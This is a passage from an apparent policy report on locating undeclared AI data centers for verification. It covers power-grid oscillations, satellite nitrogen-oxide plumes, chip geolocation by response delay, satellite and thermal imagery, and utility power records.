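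The source of a continuing oscillation is harder to locate than a single event because the oscillation has no start to time. Analysts can compare only where each sensor is in the cycle, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the load swings at 1 hertz, the wave again travels at 500 km a second, and two sensors are 600 km apart. The true delay between them could be anything from −1.2 to 1.2 seconds. If one sensor appears to lag the other by a tenth of a cycle, the true delay could be −0.9, 0.1 or 1.1 seconds, and each value puts the source on a different hyperbola. The grid also has natural frequencies, and when a load swings near one of them, the strongest oscillation may appear far from the source.

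None of these studies was an attempt to locate a data center from its power swings, and no one seems to have published a demonstration of the method on a hidden cluster.

Operators also have reasons other than secrecy to remove the swings. *EasyRider* notes that grids protect themselves by disconnecting unstable loads, and that some new data center projects have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause. It proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads changes in load over tens of seconds. On a large training cluster at Meta, Ardestani and colleagues eliminated the pulses with a small program that draws extra power when the chips would otherwise use less. Work on the problem dates back to at least 2025, when Choukse and colleagues wrote *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*, which is cited in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data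 Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026). If such measures become standard, searchers will lose this signal even from clusters that nobody is trying to hide.

### Exhaust from the power supply

A cluster with its own power station and no connection to the public grid would not disturb that grid. But if the station burns gas, it emits nitrogen oxides, polluting gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured these emissions from the gas plant that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceXAI began running turbines on trailers there in late 2025 and had 69 by August 2026.

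Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument on a satellite that stays above the same point on the equator. It maps nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. The average amount of the gas within 10 km of the plant was 50 per cent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The peak also moved from the Memphis urban area to the pixel just north of the plant, consistent with the average wind direction.

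Exhaust drifts downwind, so its source should lie close to a line drawn upwind from the point where it is detected. A second sensor gives a second line, as does the same sensor on a day when the wind blows from another direction. An error in the wind direction has the same effect as an error in a measured bearing. At a distance of 10 km, a 15-degree error puts the line 2.6 km off. Changing winds can also bend the plume, so a straight line works best close to the source.

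Gauld and colleagues used the wind for a different purpose, because they already knew where the plant was and wanted to know how much it emitted. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected TEMPO's cloud-free images for each two-week period and discarded those with wind below 3 metres per second.
2. They rotated each image around the plant until the wind pointed in the same direction in all of them, and averaged the results. The plume built up along one axis, while other pollution blurred.
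3. They subtracted a background map from before the turbines arrived, to remove the pollution from Memphis.
4. They added up the gas along lines across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed, which gives the amount flowing away from the plant each hour.
5. They multiplied the result by 1.78, because the method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven American power plants with monitors in their chimneys.

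The plume became detectable in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026 it averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the rate expected from the permit for the site's permanent turbines.

Someone searching for an unknown plant would have no point to rotate the images around. They could try every point on a grid and keep those from which a plume seems to emerge. With points 2 km apart, a 100 km by 100 km region has 2,500 points, and background pollution could cause a false alarm at any one. Gauld and colleagues knew where their plant was and still accepted plumes that began up to 10 km from it. They also knew roughly when the turbines had started, so they could choose a background map from before that date.

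The method can also miss plants that emit too little. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the turbines without modern pollution controls emitted about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 200-megawatt plant, enough for about 100,000 H100s, would emit about 190 kilograms an hour. This is slightly less than the random error in one of their two-week estimates, so detecting it would take a longer averaging period or a cleaner background. Catalysts in the exhaust would reduce the signal much further. With the controls its permit requires, the permanent plant at Southaven should emit only about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect.

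When the method works, it locates the turbines, which may be far from the data center. At Southaven the two are so close that a single pixel could contain both, but a power line can connect a plant to a much more distant cluster, or to a town. Another gas plant, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, stands about 1.5 km north of SpaceXAI's. Gauld and colleagues could rule it out because chimney monitor readings published by the US government showed emissions of only about 20 kilograms an hour. Without such records, a satellite with pixels of this size could not easily separate the two plants. TEMPO also covers only North America. Gauld and colleagues suggest that instruments in lower orbits could do similar work worldwide, though these pass over a site about once a day, while TEMPO measures every hour.

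### Response times from the chips

Data centers also exchange messages with the outside world, and the time a message takes puts a limit on distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a chip answers a server within 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away. In general,

d ≤ c T / 2

where d is the distance, T the time between question and answer, and c the speed of the signal.

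*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator could estimate a chip's location from response delays. Servers at known locations, called landmarks, each send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer correctly. The regulator converts the delay between each challenge and its answer into an estimated distance, then combines the estimates from several landmarks into a position.

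A response time gives a maximum distance rather than a range, so it places the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark, not on its edge. Cable detours, switches and the chip's own computing time all lengthen the delay, and the operator can add more on purpose. If a chip answers one landmark within 2 milliseconds and another, 300 km from the first, within 1.5 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of the first and 150 km of the second. The two circles overlap in a region about 50 km wide and 180 km long, and the chip could be anywhere inside it.

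Ordinary internet delays make the region larger. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier work that found about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edges of the network. That much extra delay in a round trip would raise the upper limit on distance by 500 km. Landmarks inside or next to large data centers would avoid much of this delay.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that operators can increase response times but can also reduce them with private fibre and very fast connections. This can mislead a verifier who relies on typical internet speeds. If messages on ordinary routes cover only half the distance that light could in the same time, a chip on a direct private line will seem to be at half its true distance. A cautious verifier would assume the fastest possible signal, which is light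 in air or a vacuum at 300,000 km a second. Even a radio link at that speed cannot return an answer within 1 millisecond from more than 150 km away.

The method is good at testing claims about where chips are. If an operator says its chips are in Singapore, and they answer a server there within 1 millisecond, they cannot be in China, which is more than 1,000 km away. They could be across the border in Malaysia or on a nearby Indonesian island. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cheap, citing estimates of under $1 million to develop the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They also mention a rudimentary version that already works on H100s. Scher and Thiergart add that the method can show a chip's general location without revealing its exact position, which may make it more acceptable to the state being checked.

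None of this helps to find a cluster whose chips do not respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot take part, and an operator can also keep working chips off the internet. When a chip does respond, the result is reliable only if nobody has copied the secret key it uses to sign its reply. A correct reply identifies an AI chip, whereas hums and plumes could come from many kinds of equipment. But the reply doesn't show how many other chips are beside it or whether they train models, so a verifier would have to query every chip in the inventory to recognise a cluster.

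### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data center operators monitor all their chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate each chip's location from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia has since released it as Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the software was free.

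The operator installs the program, which sends data on power, temperature, faults and configuration to Nvidia. Nvidia's technical introduction also describes a cryptographic check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The introduction does not mention measuring location by delay.

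On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would expand its export control programs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Fleet Intelligence will become mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the US Commerce Department uses the records in audits. It now covers more than 100,000 chips. Gauld and colleagues put Colossus 2 alone at about 770,000 chips in July.

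Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. Before exporting advanced AI chips, makers would have to include a way of verifying the chips' location. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (May 2025) reported that eight House members from both parties had introduced the bill. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

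That version does not require measuring delays. It lists several security mechanisms, including location by response time and periodic inspections, and the Commerce Department could accept any one of them (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that this is too slow and that operators could move chips before an inspection unless its timing is unpredictable.

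Accounts from the chip industry conflict on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

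In early December 2026, lawmakers were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, but did not name them.

Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, it will cover only some of the chips that a hidden cluster might use. The March text applies to covered chips only when a company exports them or transfers them within or between foreign countries, so it excludes chips that stay in the United States and chips already abroad that are not transferred. A state that makes its own AI chips could build a cluster entirely from chips that don't have to respond to an American server.

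## Satellite images give a position without triangulation

A satellite can fix a position without a second station. Its operator knows where it was and which way its camera pointed when it took a picture, so each pixel gives a bearing from a known place. The object in the pixel is normally on the Earth's surface, so it lies where the line of sight meets that surface. For a satellite 600 km directly overhead, an error of a thousandth of a degree in the camera's direction shifts the calculated position by about 10 metres, a small fraction of the length of a large data center. False crossings do not arise, because each object in the picture has its own pixels.

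Searchers still have to choose where to look and recognise what is there. Identifying data center equipment requires pixels no larger than about 50 centimetres, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group. China, for example, covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so an image of the whole country at that resolution would have about 38 trillion pixels. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China once would cost at least $144 million, and the images would soon be out of date. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images, but its analysts or their software still have to examine them.

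Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide coarser images for free, with pixels 10 metres wide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt AI facility fits on about 2,000 square metres, which is 20 Sentinel-2 pixels or 8,000 pixels of 50 centimetres. Twenty pixels are enough to detect cleared land or a new roof, but not a cooling fan. Searchers can therefore watch for new construction in the free images and buy sharper ones only for sites that look promising. In a country that builds as much as China, there may still be many such sites.

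### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group compiles its public list of AI data centers. The group finds most candidates through text: company announcements, news stories, other people's databases, social media posts and its own earlier research. It uses images once it has a rough location.

For example, Epoch AI learned from *The New York Times* about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in, saw buildings that could be data centers, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Before they opened any images, written reports had narrowed the search to a county of about 1,900 square kilometres, one five-thousandth of the area of China.

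While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident. Such finds depend on data centers being close together, as they often are near strong power and fibre connections. An operator who wanted to avoid notice would have a reason to build elsewhere.

If nobody had written about a cluster, Epoch AI's researchers would not know which county to start in. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images a poor way to find data centers from scratch, partly because recent images are harder to get than old ones and partly because a finished site changes little from month to month.

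Once the researchers have a building in view, they look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

1. Cooling equipment stands on the roof or around the building. From above it looks like rectangular units with fans on top, or with dark holes where the fans are.
2. Backup generators, usually diesel, form regular rows of smaller rectangles beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
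3. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can tell backup generators from chillers because generators have no visible fans, and that a building of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Local practice also matters, since operators in China often put substations inside a plain rectangular building, and those in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may do the same. According to the study, its descriptions come mainly from large American sites and are guidelines rather than rules.

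### From fans to megawatts

Cooling equipment also indicates how large a data center is. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

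total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less on the ground.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually converts 3 gallons a minute to 4,396 watts of cooling, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1 per cent of the estimate from the image.

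Omaha is a favourable case. The specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value where it had another figure for comparison. But the researchers adjusted the model using reference data after finding larger errors at first, so these comparisons are a weaker test than predictions made in advance.

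Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a bigger error than the model's uncertainty. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for the same fan area.

Some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, have no obvious external fans to count, yet these data centers can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A searcher who looked only for fans would currently miss large AI sites that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch AI leaves these data centers out of its cooling model and expects their design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack.

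The researchers check their figures against permits where they can. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes show the layout of the whole site. Operators often buy enough backup to cover peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less, so generator capacity can understate a site's power demand. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on reported figures, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

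These errors matter little for locating a cluster. If Epoch AI estimates that a site can draw 100 megawatts, the true figure could be 50 or 200 without changing the site's location, and either would put the site far above the draft treaty's 16-chip limit.

### How much of the world's computing Epoch AI has mapped

In November 2025, Epoch AI launched the list with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. The list now covers 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it accounted for 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

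Many of the sites missing from Epoch AI's catalogue may be public knowledge, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024. It also acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share. The 46 per cent figure measures how much a small research group has catalogued in about a year, so it cannot be used as the probability of finding a hidden site.

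Coverage is thinner where documents are scarce. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. SemiAnalysis, which sells its data, now tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and puts total capacity, counting data centers of all kinds, above 24 gigawatts.

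### Horinger, where permits are harder to get

Satellite images can help show what a site is used for even when there are fewer documents to check them against, as with Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus's North, South and West zones, which all contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. AI servers need far more cooling than that, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably does not house powerful AI chips.

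That left two buildings in the South zone and two in the West, all with dense cooling equipment. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. So cooling density can distinguish some AI data centers from ordinary ones, which Scher and Thiergart thought satellite images were unlikely to do. But a cryptocurrency mine could have equally dense cooling, and the inference also relied on Huawei's own documents, which mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

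The images also helped to show when each building started work. In one, condensed water vapour hung above at least one cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts". Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each colour, while a fan at rest looks sharp. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a dated history of the site:

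| Date | What was visible | Epoch AI's conclusion | Total IT power in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | Construction had begun | None |
| February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, two other shells going up | No building was running yet | None |
| June 2025 | Coloured ghosts on Building 1's fans | Building 1 was running | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane but no vapour above Building 4 | Building 4 was not yet at full capacity | 42 MW |
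| May 2026 | Ghosts on Building 4's fans, cars parked outside | Building 4 was running | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Ghosts on Building 5's fans | Building 5 was running | 170 MW |

Epoch AI expects Building 2, the last of the four, to open in December 2026. It based that date on a local government notice that the building had passed a completion filing around 23 September, and allowed three months to install servers. With Building 2 included, its timeline reaches 216 megawatts rather than 286, apparently because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the share of racks reportedly in use across the Horinger area, about 76 per cent. That percentage came from a report and could not have been determined from images of the roof.

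The number and type of chips at the site also have to be inferred, even though its position is known to within metres. Cottier and Bye estimated that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumption that chips go into service four months after sale. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

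Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs. They found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the operator VNET at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and Huawei's site at Wuhu. Their search supports the claim that analysts can map a large programme from abroad, but Horinger was never secret. Officials held a ceremony when work began, and the campus is in a designated development zone.

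### What images added to announcements at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with public statements at two sites. One was a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, designed with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and the images confirmed this. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a dark strip, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a road.

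An image from 3 April 2025 showed unfinished foundations. On 21 April Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but later images showed workers still laying slabs in late May and June, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising only an initial phase, in December 2026.

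The earliest image in the Ajman study is the most relevant to an unreported site. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the plot held two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Nothing in the image suggested a data center. The study could trace the building back to that stage because its author already knew that the plot would become a data center.

The other site was Colossus 1 in Memphis. Images showed three substations, rows of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. A third substation looked about the same size, which suggested it could also supply about 150 megawatts, and this agreed with the utility's later plans. Estimates based on the cooling equipment covered a much wider range, about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with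 a published capacity of 300. The study is only a partly independent check on Epoch AI's method because its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images.

Pictures also exposed a breach at Colossus 1. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. It began to dismantle the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. The aerial photographs came from a specially commissioned aeroplane flight, which a foreign state would need permission to make, but the study argues that satellite images could have supported the same count.

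In both cases the analysts knew the address and had a claim to test. An image can quite easily show that a statement such as "the frame is finished" or "we have 15 turbines" is false, because the statement specifies what should be visible. Analysts looking for an undeclared site have no such statement to check.

### The 10-megawatt threshold

Software can examine far more buildings than analysts can. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

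Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were tested. A classifier that missed a quarter of all large data centers would have about a 6 per cent chance of a perfect score on ten sites, whereas a perfect score on fifty would be good evidence that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of them.

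Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false alarm rate, which is needed to judge how useful the program would be in a real search. If it examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to check 10,000 buildings that are not data centers. A 2023 estimate they cite, which was probably too low, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Even at the upper figure, false alarms would outnumber real data centers of that size by more than seven to one.

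The better reason to expect a threshold near 10 megawatts is that the cooling equipment changes there. Koopmanschap and Barten compare designs at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers serve 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², and 3 per cent of smaller ones |
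| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Two to six small units with outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units cool 43 per cent of commercial buildings |

Large cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI facility has to remove as much heat as a very large building but occupies perhaps a ninth of the floor area at which cooling towers become common, so an array of towers beside it is noticeable. At 1 megawatt the operator can use air-cooled chillers instead, which would look normal on a hotel. Central chillers serve only 3 per cent of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States, but that is still more than 170,000 places to check. At 100 kilowatts the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

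The change is gradual, so the 10-megawatt threshold is only a rough guide. Amazon's standard buildings probably use well over 10 megawatts but have no obvious fans, while a 3-megawatt cluster might stand out in a village, which has no hospitals or supermarkets to confuse it with. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open research shows. The threshold also applies only to undisguised buildings.

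How much computing ten megawatts supports depends on the chips. Counting everything on the site, it can run only about 5,000 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to match about 10,000 H100s. The amount of cooling equipment depends on the power, so each more efficient generation of chips lets an operator fit more computing below the threshold.

### Thermal images

A cluster has to release its heat, so thermal satellites might help find one. They record infrared radiation, which surfaces give off more of as they get warmer. The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images of the world's land, with pixels about 100 metres wide. SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper ones. In December 2025, it released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mining company's data center in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest in the United States (SatVu, 2025). SatVu says the image shows activity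 in the cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment.

A large data hall's roof covers about one hectare, which is one Landsat pixel or about 800 SatVu pixels. Pixel size matters because each pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it. A group of chillers measuring 20 by 20 metres and 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings would cover 4 per cent of a Landsat pixel and raise the measured temperature by about 0.4 degrees. A patch of dark tarmac could easily have the same effect. In SatVu's image, the chillers would cover about 33 pixels and appear as a distinct warm shape.

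Even a sharp image captures very little of the heat. The extra power that a warm surface radiates is

R = ε σ A (T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)

where A is its area, T₁ its temperature and T₀ that of its surroundings, both in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε describes how well the surface radiates, and is close to 1 for most roofing materials. For a roof of 1 hectare at 30 degrees Celsius, among surroundings at 20,

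R ≈ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 10,000 × (303⁴ − 293⁴) ≈ 600,000 watts

or 0.6 megawatts. If the building uses 100 megawatts, the extra radiation from its roof accounts for 0.6 per cent of the load. Air blowing over the roof might carry off another megawatt or so. To radiate the full 100 megawatts, the roof would have to be at about 380 degrees Celsius.

Nearly all the rest leaves through the cooling equipment as warm air or water vapour, or in water that flows off the site. Thermal satellites image the ground using infrared wavelengths at which clear air is almost transparent, so warm exhaust air is nearly invisible to them. They mainly detect the fans, coils and casings that the air warms on its way out.

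The temperature of those surfaces depends on the cooling method as well as the power. Suppose two sites each release 100 megawatts through equipment covering 2,000 square metres as seen from above. Dry coolers running 15 degrees warmer than their surroundings would radiate about 0.18 megawatts extra, while evaporative towers running 5 degrees warmer would radiate about 0.06 megawatts extra. The site with dry coolers would look three times as bright, although both sites use the same power.

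Sunlight adds a larger error by day. Full midday sun delivers about 10 megawatts to a hectare. A one-hectare white roof that absorbs 30 per cent of this takes in 3 megawatts, while a dark one that absorbs 90 per cent takes in 9. The colour of a roof can therefore affect its temperature far more than the computers below it do. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when the sun has been heating roofs for some hours. Images taken late on a clear night avoid most of this problem. Even then, thermal brightness depends on the cooling method, the roof and the weather as well as the chips, so it does not convert directly into megawatts.

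Thermal images are more useful for showing whether a known site is running. In a visible image, an empty data hall looks much like a busy one, apart from small signs such as fan ghosts and vapour, which condenses only when the air is cool or damp enough. In a thermal image, a row of warm chillers beside a row of cold ones suggests that the operator has started up half the building. Comparing images of the same equipment over several months is more reliable than comparing different sites, because the materials and the cooling method stay the same. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center began operating and to identify its equipment.

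Repeated images may also help to pick out candidates. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling at all hours. An office building, by contrast, cools after its occupants leave. Testing for this requires images at several times of day, which Landsat does not routinely provide. A steady temperature would also fit a telephone exchange, a cold store, a factory that never shuts or the bitcoin mine at Rockdale.

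## Electricity totals and chip counts limit size, not position

A building that stays warm all night usually draws power all night too, and if that power comes from the grid, a utility has a record of it. The record measures the site's power use more directly than a count of its cooling fans does. But a meter measures only the total load connected behind it, not the distance or direction to that load. The record can narrow a cluster's location to a country, a district or a single plot of land, depending on which part of the grid it covers.

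### From a national balance to a single meter

The broadest record is a power balance. For any part of a grid,

U = G + I − X − L − K

where G is the power generated there, I and X are imports and exports, L is the loss in lines and transformers, and K is the power that known customers use. The remainder U is unexplained.

A hidden cluster adds to U only if searchers have left its consumption out of K. If the operator pays the bills in the name of a paper mill, the utility will count the cluster's consumption as the mill's, and its books will balance. A foreign searcher would have to estimate K independently, from how much electricity the area's homes and factories should use. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

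Suppose a region uses 20 gigawatts on average and its accounts are accurate to 1 per cent, or 200 megawatts. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 H100s, is well within that error. An unexplained 100 megawatts would not show that a cluster exists, because a region without one could easily have the same gap. More years of data don't help if the error is constant, for example because the grid operator always underestimates losses. Comparing one year with the next cancels a constant error, but ordinary growth can then mask the cluster, since a 1 per cent rise in demand also adds 200 megawatts.

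Suppose the same cluster is connected to a substation that handles 200 megawatts. A 1 per cent error there is 2 megawatts, and the cluster accounts for half the load, so anyone with the substation's readings would notice when the cluster started up.

If the region covers 100,000 square kilometres and has 100 such substations, each serves about 1,000 square kilometres on average, the area of a circle with an 18 km radius. Sharp satellite images of that area would cost as little as $15,000. A large cluster may also have its own substation, as Colossus 1 does, in which case the reading narrows the search to the substation's immediate surroundings.

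The table applies the same 1 per cent error at each level. The national row assumes that China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year.

| Record | Load covered | Error of 1 per cent | The error in H100s | Area it confines the site to | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National balance, China | 1,100 GW | 11 GW | 5–6 million | 9.6 million km² | Nobody, if published figures are honest |
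| Regional balance | 20 GW | 200 MW | 100,000 | 100,000 km² | Nobody, if the state publishes regional figures |
| Substation | 200 MW | 2 MW | 1,000 | About 1,000 km², or one site if nothing else uses it | Grid operator |
| Customer's meter | 100 MW | 1 MW | 500 | One site | Utility |

The useful records are also the easiest for a hostile state to withhold. Power monitoring needs a utility's cooperation, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a serious limit in adversarial cases. Wasil and colleagues suggest stealing the grid data or installing devices to measure grid activity.

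These areas are nested, with a meter's plot inside a substation's district and the district inside a region, so they don't cross at a point as two bearings do. Once a searcher has the substation's readings, the regional total adds nothing about position, and a second set of readings from the same substation only improves the estimate of size. In every row, the position comes from someone else's map of the grid.

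### Flat loads

Records for individual customers show how consumption changes over the day. A simple measure of this is the load factor, average power divided by peak power. An office that draws 1 megawatt for ten hours and 0.2 megawatts for the other fourteen has a load factor of 53 per cent. A training cluster that runs around the clock would come much closer to 100 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as a high, continuous load with little variation between day and night.

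Real clusters are less steady than this suggests. Their average load is well below capacity, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance. These interruptions need not follow office hours, so the load still looks different from an office's. A crashed training run would also cause a brief dip. Repeated dips might in principle help distinguish a cluster from a cold store, but hourly readings would average out an interruption of a few minutes and would not show the second-by-second swings.

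Many other customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI clusters, because their computers also run day and night. The 137 mines in the US government's 2024 tally have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. But some mines switch off when electricity is expensive, which an AI operator would be reluctant to do during a training run.

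Ordinary data centers are more numerous. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate was 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with a 70 per cent confidence interval. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it probably misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. It is also out of date. SemiAnalysis now tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with an average capacity of roughly 24 megawatts, so several hundred could be above 10 megawatts in China alone.

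Searching a few thousand flat loads is still practical for a government with the utility's customer list, because inspectors can visit each address. The list grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Pilz and Heim estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, the power of about 100 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure. In the United States, millions of other customers, such as supermarkets with large freezers, could hide a load of that size.

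### Generating power off the grid

An operator can leave all these records by generating power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten call relatively straightforward at any scale. The site then needs fuel and a power plant, both of which searchers can look for. The rate at which a generator burns fuel is

F = P / (η × h)

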